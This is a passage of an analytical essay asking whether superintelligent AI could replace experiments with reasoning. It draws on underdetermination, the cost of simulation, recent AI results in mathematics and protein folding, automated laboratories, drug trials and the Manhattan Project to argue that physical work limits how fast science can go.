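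The essay's historical evidence is weaker. Its author estimates that innovation went three to four times faster during the Second World War, and cites radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as examples. But engineers had radar working before the war, and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before it began. The Manhattan Project needed enormous new factories to produce its uranium and plutonium, so it is better evidence for the power of money and construction than for the power of thought.

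A more careful version of the argument appears in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, for the reason Amdahl's law gives. But they argue that such minds would notice they were waiting for results and would work on shortening the wait.

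Some of their suggestions resemble the four above, but others are new. An AI could run several tests in one experiment and accept messy data, because a fast thinker needs very little time to untangle the results. It could ask a laboratory for one bacterium carrying the genes for every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs separately. It might design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it wouldn't have to wait for human technicians. Or it could take its ten best guesses, build a device that works whichever of them is true, and skip the tests.

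As an example of the last tactic, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave GPS satellites one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This kind of hedging makes sense when the right answer is certainly among the guesses and each extra guess is easy to include. It works badly in medicine, because a patient can't take ten drugs in the hope that one helps and the other nine do no harm.

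They also compare software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, while engineers who build probes think for much longer before a launch and include instruments that they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet. People do replace tests with thought when tests become expensive. But even after all that thought, the engineers still test a probe by shaking, heating and freezing it on the ground before they trust it.

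The supplement's evidence on speed is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. They finished $300 million under budget and two years early, which is about 15% faster than planned. More impressively, they did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods, which suggests that a team with those methods at the start could have saved most of the time. But the methods came from a decade of laboratory work, and the example doesn't show how much of that decade pure thought could have saved.

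*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) notes that companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. The essay argues that if the supply of scientists limits research now, it would be a strange coincidence if research were also going as fast as experiments allow. More scientists would find quicker methods, such as a small, clever experiment that gives the same information as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

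This is a reasonable argument that some speed-up is available, but it has two problems if used to claim more. First, a well-run laboratory divides its budget between people and equipment so that an extra dollar on either brings the same benefit. A shortage of both at once is therefore a normal result of good management and doesn't require a coincidence. Second, knowing that research is below the limit doesn't tell us how far below it is. Loosemore and Goertzel say that a thousandfold increase in intelligence might bring a thousand years of science in one year, but only on the assumption that experiments don't become a significant constraint within that range, which is the point in dispute.

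### When two theories fit the same data

All these tactics help a reasoner gather or use evidence, but they don't help when the evidence that would decide the question doesn't exist yet. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. When two or more theories fit every existing observation, thinking about those observations can't show which one is true.

Suppose a mind has seen only video of apples falling in a room and is considering two hypotheses.

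- *Uniform fall.* Everything accelerates downward at 9.8 metres per second squared, and objects have no effect on one another.
- *Mutual attraction.* All masses attract one another, and the apples fall because a huge unseen mass lies beneath the floor.

| Observation | Uniform fall | Mutual attraction |
|---|---|---|
| One apple, after one second | Falls 4.9 m | Falls 4.9 m |
| Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, after one second | Both fall 4.9 m and stay the same distance apart | Both fall 4.9 m and move closer by less than the width of an atom |
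| A small ball hanging beside a 158-kilogram lead ball | No sideways pull | A sideways pull equal to the weight of about 15 micrograms |

No webcam could detect the difference in the second row, and titotal points out that the slightest draught would hide it. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change beliefs, shows what the video is worth. If *U* is uniform fall, *M* is mutual attraction and *D* is the data, then

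$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(U\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid U)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(U)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the same video, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't move. A mind that starts at fifty-fifty stays there whether it sees three frames or three million. The hypotheses predict different results for the experiment in the third row, so one result moves the odds more than any amount of video. Henry Cavendish did that experiment in 1798, measuring the pull with a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out the wind.

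When the data fit two hypotheses equally well, a reasoner can still prefer the simpler one, which is a good habit but leads to the wrong answer here. Mutual attraction requires a hidden object more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything on camera, so a mind that had seen only the room would probably choose uniform fall. One commenter on titotal's post replied that simplicity is harder to judge than this, because the equations of general relativity are short and a mind that knew enough physics might find them as natural as Newton's. Another argued that real apples and grass depend on chemistry, so a superintelligence could ask which laws of physics allow them to exist. titotal answered that both pictures in the post, an apple and a patch of grass, came from computer graphics programs, and neither program contained a theory of gravity.

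Yudkowsky's sentence mostly survives this objection, because he said only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. The LessWrong wiki's summary of the story makes an even weaker claim, that people could get from a frame or two to something like Galileo's law that a falling object has constant acceleration, which is the uniform-fall hypothesis. A superintelligence might well list the true theory within seconds, but it could not rely on that theory to build anything until some observation had ruled out the others.

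In Yudkowsky's story, a whole planet of geniuses studies the first picture for years and is left with two kinds of theory. One treats the picture as a projection from five dimensions, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Ten years later the second picture begins, and within 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, the automaton theories have failed. After the third picture, the geniuses have to make a major change to the equations that everyone had admired. Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how far reasoning can go, but his characters still have to wait for data at the points where their theories disagree.

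In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was causing the odd motion of Uranus, and observers in Berlin found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. In 1859 he explained the odd motion of Mercury in the same way. Astronomers spent decades looking for this second planet, which they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier's reasoning was equally good both times, and only observations through a telescope could show that his first prediction was right and his second was wrong.

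The strongest example Yudkowsky and Soares offer is general relativity. They say careful thinkers could already tell Einstein was right before Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson photographed starlight bending around the Sun in 1919, because his theory explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. In their view, the rule that only new observations count as evidence is a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

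They are largely right about this case. They put the wait for the eclipse result at eight years, which is correct only if counted from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for how much the sun bends starlight. That figure was half the right one. He corrected it in 1915 by completing his theory, three and a half years before anyone measured the effect. But he could solve the remaining problem by thought because astronomers had already spent generations timing Mercury, and rival theories made different predictions for those records.

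The rule about new observations would also help reasoners without human weaknesses, because anyone who searches through millions of hypotheses will find some that fit the old data by luck. Yudkowsky's characters deal with this by showing talented students only the first 32 rows of a picture and asking them to predict the other 224. So old data can test a new theory, as long as nobody has used them to construct it.

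### Calculating instead of testing

When scientists already know the relevant laws, they can sometimes calculate what an experiment would show. *Think Twice* predicts that superintelligences will do this on a vast scale. Once experiments had confirmed part of a model, the superintelligences could run that part millions of times faster than reality and extract rules of thumb from the results. Engineers already design bridges roughly this way.

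Physicists have had the basic equation for atoms and molecules, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926, and chemistry follows from it in principle. The trouble is that every electron affects every other one, so nobody can solve for them separately. The most direct method divides space into a grid with *K* points in each direction and stores one number for every possible arrangement of the *N* electrons. That takes

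$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only ten grid points in each direction, the calculation needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so a computer a thousand times larger could handle one more electron.

Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal works on one of the standard problems, calculating the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and what light a solar cell absorbs. A fast method called the local density approximation, or LDA, treats the electrons as a smooth cloud, and its computing time grows with roughly the cube of their number. It often gets band gaps badly wrong, sometimes by a factor of two. A more accurate method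 called GW has a computing time that grows with roughly the fourth power. Suppose LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and the two methods differ only in how their computing time grows.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A thousand times more computing power would let GW, a method for calculating the electronic structure of materials, handle about 5.6 times as many electrons, but its answers would still not be exact. In 2006, Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested a careful version of GW, and its predicted band gaps were off by roughly 7% for calcium oxide and 11% for zinc oxide. No current method guarantees an error below 1% for every material.

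A superintelligence might find a better method. Nobody has proved that the present methods are close to the best possible, and other accurate methods may not need computation that grows as fast as the direct method's. But mathematics determines how much accuracy a given amount of computation can achieve. A superintelligence could discover that limit but could not change it. Nobody knows whether a fast and accurate method exists for every material.

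Calculations can replace many experiments because useful answers rarely have to be exact. Materials scientists often start with a thousand candidates, discard 900 with a rough calculation and 90 more with a slower one, then make the last ten in a laboratory. The calculations replace 990 of the 1,000 experiments, and an error of 10% does little harm in such a search. Programs can also learn from past measurements to predict results without solving the underlying equations, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins.

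A designer has a further advantage over a scientist, because she can choose which problems to face. An engineer who can't predict how a turbulent flow will behave can often redesign the machine so that the flow stays smooth. She needs only one working design that avoids the problems she can't solve.

Better reasoning helps less when a plan has many untested steps. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of working and nobody checks anything along the way, the whole plan works only 35% of the time. In theory, three independent alternatives at every step, each with the same 90% chance, would raise that to 99%. But alternatives that come from one simulation are not independent, because an error in the model may ruin all three. The simplest way to discover such an error is to run an experiment by building the first step and examining it.

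Simulations also need facts about the particular thing they describe. No one can work out from the laws of physics alone which impurities are in a certain block of silicon or which mutations are in a certain tumour, so someone has to measure them. Measuring is usually much quicker than a long programme of experiments, but it still requires contact with the object, which a faster computer can't replace.

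### Which problems yield to reasoning

Reasoning can replace most experiments when people already know the relevant laws, have plenty of data to distinguish the remaining possibilities, and can check an answer easily. For example, engineers understand the mechanics of robots well, so an AI can practise controlling one in simulation for the equivalent of years, and anyone can see within minutes whether the real robot falls over. Much of software engineering is easier still, because the tests also run on a computer.

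Kelly and Amodei both point out that particle physics lacks data. A reader of *Think Twice* called the Large Hadron Collider the best example of where intelligence helps least, because accelerators improve far more slowly than computer chips. A superintelligence might design a smaller accelerator or find a clue in old records, but if rival theories make the same predictions for all the old records, someone has to produce new collisions to decide between them.

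Weather forecasting shows that the three conditions are not always enough. Meteorologists know the laws, collect enormous amounts of data and can easily check each forecast the next day. They still can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months from now, because weather is chaotic (one of the limits on Amodei's list) and tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until they make the forecast useless.

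Better reasoning could replace only some of the experiments needed to treat ageing, Kelly's favourite example. Biologists have published more than any person could read, and a superintelligence might well find treatments in that literature that everyone has missed. It could reduce a thousand candidates to ten and test those on cells and short-lived animals at the same time. Finding out whether a treatment lets people live longer would still be slow. Researchers could save time by measuring some marker in the blood instead of waiting for deaths, and they could use decades of stored samples and death records to find markers that predict survival. But those records come from people who never took the new drug. They can show that people with a low level of some protein live longer, but not whether a drug that lowers the protein would lengthen anyone's life. To learn that, someone has to give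 the drug to people and wait.

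## What has AI sped up in science so far, and what has it not?

The arguments about reasoning and experiments relied mostly on thought experiments and past science, but AI systems have now done enough research for a direct comparison between fields. If physical work sets the pace, AI should have sped up research most in fields that need the fewest physical tests, and less in those that need cells, furnaces or patients. The results so far roughly fit this pattern, although few groups have measured the speed-up properly.

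### Mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for experiments or materials. AI has improved faster in mathematics than in almost any other field. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for testing AI, each with a known answer, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days.

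In July 2025 the best model solved only 5 or 6% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and zero for most other leading models. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one problem. This score comes from a table in OpenAI's launch announcement, which the software company Vellum reproduces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%.

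The last score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another seven in June 2026. Before that, a model could lose marks for a right answer to a faulty problem. But the corrections explain little of the rise. The best model of July 2025 solved only three problems, which is about a tenth of the set even if all 19 faulty ones are left out.

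A second worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of those 20 and 25% of the problems OpenAI could see. The difference could be chance, but leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

Unsolved problems are a harder test. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 open conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each conjecture. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August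 2026, so solving two is a better result than it sounds.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros in this strip have a real part of exactly 1/2, is still unproved.

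OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, and only about one in eleven led to a published result. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each published result took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for years. OpenAI says the zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, and it probably took far more computing.

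Outsiders can't yet confirm how the model worked. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat this claim as unverified until other people can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier batch of ten from OpenAI used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

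### Checking the proofs

About 42% of the main results in the October release came with a complete proof in Lean, by Leech and colleagues' count, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third. Human readers have to check the rest. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one because it contained a sign error and two because they relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, and a representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

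By late November nobody had finished checking the 700 AI-generated mathematics papers that OpenAI had published. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

When a proof is written in Lean, the computer checks that the conclusion follows, but people must still check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to the company's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge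 then found that the Lean code and the paper contained different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

AI is also speeding up the checking of proofs. In early September a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean. By 9 November the company said it could do this in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast. Quanta Magazine also reports that the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by any one person. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and fixable.

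Human understanding has not sped up in the same way. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI has also held back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, while a committee of five physicists tries to decide whether it is correct. This delay matters to anyone who values mathematics for the understanding it gives people, but it need not slow down AI systems, which need only a correct Lean file to use a theorem in their next proof.

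Mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can do difficult original thinking quickly and cheaply. It is much weaker evidence about other sciences, because very few of them have anything like Lean, which lets a computer confirm a proof in minutes. For example, no program can confirm within minutes that a drug works.

### AlphaFold and the protein archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by trying every possibility looks hopeless. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes to try. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against a fast takeoff. In a passage quoted in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he listed some important cases of protein folding among the problems that become exponentially harder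 as they grow.

The essay responds that such proofs of difficulty usually concern perfect answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is one such problem, yet by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Natural proteins are also far from the worst case, because evolution has mostly kept chains that fold reliably.

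AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, made the point much more forcefully. John Jumper and colleagues described the second version in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). Given a sequence of amino acids, it works roughly as follows:

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If a mutation at position 20 usually comes with another at position 75, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein.
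3. A neural network turns these clues into an estimate of how each pair of amino acids lies relative to the other.
4. A second network places the whole chain in three dimensions, and the program runs the result through both networks several more times to refine it.
5. It gives each part of the structure a confidence score out of 100.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a blind competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters have solved.

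AlphaFold depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Experimenters had spent months or years on many of them, typically growing crystals of a protein and firing X-rays at them. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, the whole collection would have cost $17 billion. Nobody has shown that a system could reach the same accuracy from the laws of physics without these examples.

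Several groups have tested whether AlphaFold's predictions can replace new experiments. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with raw X-ray data for 102 crystals. Many matched the data very well. But even in the parts with the highest confidence scores, errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about 10% of those parts were too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design.

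The predictions still save crystallographers a great deal of work. X-ray data alone don't determine a structure, because the detector loses part of the information about the waves. Researchers used to recover it with extra experiments, but a rough model of the protein can often fill the gap. Terwilliger's group used AlphaFold's models to automatically solve 87% of 215 structures that had originally needed those experiments. This removed a slow step, though the group still needed X-ray data from real crystals.

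Drug designers have had mixed results with AI. Jiankun Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, used computers to screen huge libraries of molecules against two human receptors, using both AlphaFold's structures and experimental ones. They then made and tested hundreds of the molecules, and the two kinds of structure led to working molecules about equally often. Newer programs, including AlphaFold 3, predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested such programs on about 2,600 cases published after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell sharply for cases unlike the training examples, so researchers still have to determine those structures by experiment.

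### Laboratories run by AI and robots

Self-driving laboratories are meant to do new experiments faster, whereas AlphaFold reuses the results of past ones. The best-known is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces, grind up the product and examine it with X-rays. Software chooses the recipes, partly by learning from published ones, and changes them when they fail. A chemist might spend months on one compound. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

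Other chemists soon disputed the result. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was that the software had not distinguished ordered crystals from disordered ones. The targets came from calculations in which two metals occupied separate, regular positions in a crystal. In real samples the two metals often mix at random, which can produce a very similar X-ray pattern, and chemists already knew many of these mixed versions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that a human expert could do a better analysis.

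The A-Lab's robots worked around the clock and made dozens of compounds, so the lab did speed up the physical work, but it failed at interpreting the results. Reading an X-ray pattern requires judgement, unlike checking a Lean proof. When a laboratory makes samples faster than anyone can identify them, identification becomes the bottleneck.

In 2025, Fernando Delgado-Licona and colleagues at North Carolina State University reduced the time an automated chemistry laboratory spends waiting. Such a laboratory ordinarily mixes the ingredients, waits up to an hour while they react, and then takes a measurement. The group instead kept the ingredients flowing through a thin channel, changed the mixture continuously and took a reading every half second. They collected at least ten times as much data in the same time while making quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit coloured light. The reactions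 went no faster, but the machine no longer stood idle during them. *Think Twice* predicted savings of this kind, though this reaction suits the method unusually well, and people had chosen the problem and built the apparatus.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to make protein production cheaper, using the contents of cells instead of living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for the robots to test, using the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of making a standard test protein fell 40%, from the previous best of $698 a gram to $422. People still prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved the protocols. The companies tested only one protein, so the same mixture may not work as well for others.

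The six rounds are more informative than the 36,000 mixtures, because they had to run one after another. A reasoner that needed only three rounds would have halved the minimum time. The companies did not give the same robots to human scientists or to a conventional optimisation program, so nobody can say how much of the saving came from GPT-5's reasoning and how much from the ability to run so many tests.

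In other projects AI does the planning and people do all the laboratory work. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built a system called Robin that read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed drugs to test. Researchers tried them on retinal cells and gave the data to Robin, which analysed them and proposed more drugs. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. FutureHouse said in May 2025 that the whole project had taken about two and a half months. That is quick, but the experiments used cells in dishes, and it would take a clinical trial to find out whether ripasudil saves anyone's sight.

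### Does advice help people at the bench?

Most laboratories have few robots, so an AI system has to work through people, whose skill may be a bottleneck. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested how AI advice affects beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted biology tasks in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

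Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the group without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, but this difference could have been due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a huge benefit from the models of mid-2025, but its results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

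The trial also doesn't show how much later models would help. Participants used AI from summer 2025, when the best model could solve about one in sixteen of the Tier 4 mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of them. Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee useful advice about a contaminated dish, so newer models might help beginners a great deal more or only slightly more. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Beginners are also a special case, because experienced biologists already have the practical skills and may benefit mainly from better ideas.

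Anthropic offered an example of the second kind on 23 September 2026, when it announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and new ones have often become laboratory tools. But a research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

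If that account is right, Claude started with the results of four years of other people's work. It may still have made an important contribution, since a good reader can notice what others missed in their own data. But the time Claude took can't be fairly compared with the four years, because Claude built on that work rather than repeating it. Other speed-up claims could mislead in the same way. The last step of a discovery is often short, so an AI system that joins at the end can seem to have done years of research in days.

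### Drug development

Drug development depends more on slow physical tests than any other field discussed here. Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated that discovery and preclinical work take about five and a half years. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, used trials from 2011 to 2020 to calculate the length and success rate of each later stage.

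| Stage | Average time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | 5.5 years | – |
| Phase 1 (safety, in a small group) | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 (first real test of benefit) | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 (large comparison) | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Developing a drug takes about 16 years in total, and fewer than 8% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach patients. If AI made everything before the first trial instantaneous, the remaining stages would still take ten and a half years, so a successful drug would arrive only about 1.5 times as fast.

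The clearest case of faster discovery is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. It says it had a candidate ready for preclinical testing after 18 months. By Paul and colleagues' figures, this stage usually takes about four and a half years, so Insilico saved about three of the sixteen years it usually takes to develop a drug.

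In a Phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China received either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, because the disease normally gets steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was mainly meant to test safety. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real.

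Zasocitinib, a drug for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Its current owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in two Phase 3 trials. It is only partly an AI success, because chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it with physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

Other drugs developed with AI have failed in the usual ways. DSP-1181, which its developers promoted in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, did not advance past Phase 1. Recursion Pharmaceuticals used AI to find a new use for an existing compound, REC-994, in a disease of blood vessels in the brain. The company dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer treatment had not confirmed early signs of benefit.

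AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. On the figures in the table, companies have to start about 13 drugs in Phase 1 for each one that reaches patients. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would cut that to between six and seven. Each trial would take just as long, but the same hospitals and volunteers would produce twice as many new medicines. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. Four of ten had passed Phase 2, but ten drugs are too few to tell whether that is better than the usual 29%. AI seems to find it easier to make safe, well-behaved molecules than to identify which protein to target, and the choice of protein usually decides whether a drug works.

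The ten and a half years can be shortened. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Governments paid for factories before the results came in, companies overlapped the trial phases and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Little of this depended on better reasoning. The final trial of 30,000 people gave a first answer in under four months because infections were so common that 95 volunteers had already fallen ill. A trial in a disease that progresses over five years can't give an answer that quickly unless doctors already have an early marker they trust.

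## How often has knowing how something works been enough to build it?

Physicists understood nuclear fission more than six years before anyone had an atomic bomb. German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. By the end of 1939, researchers in several countries had published the central facts, including that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. The United States began its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project's accounts survive, so we can see what work it took to get from the physics to the bomb.

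### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

By the end of 1945, the Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down that total by site, using figures from an official history.

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
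| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |

The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80% of the project's money went on plants to produce the enriched uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the focus of most accounts of the bomb, cost 4%. Nearly three-quarters of the total seems to have gone on construction and other one-off costs rather than on running the sites. By 1945 about 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge and 6,000 at Los Alamos, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

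Wellerstein explains Germany's failure in the same way. German physicists were wrong about several things but not far behind in their understanding. Germany never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial programme, and he thinks this mattered much more than whether Werner Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

If all the work at Los Alamos and in the other research programmes had been free, the project would have cost only about 8% less. Better reasoning could also have saved money on the plants, because the project tried several production methods at once, not knowing which would succeed, and built the heavy-water plants only as a backup. If perfect foresight had halved spending at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the whole project would have cost a little under 60% of what it did, but it would still have been an enormous construction programme. Costs are an imperfect guide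 to time, because Los Alamos worked on the design while the other sites were producing the material.

### What later countries saved

After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which removed the biggest risk in starting a programme. *Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, gives approximate dates for the programmes that followed.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years |
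|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

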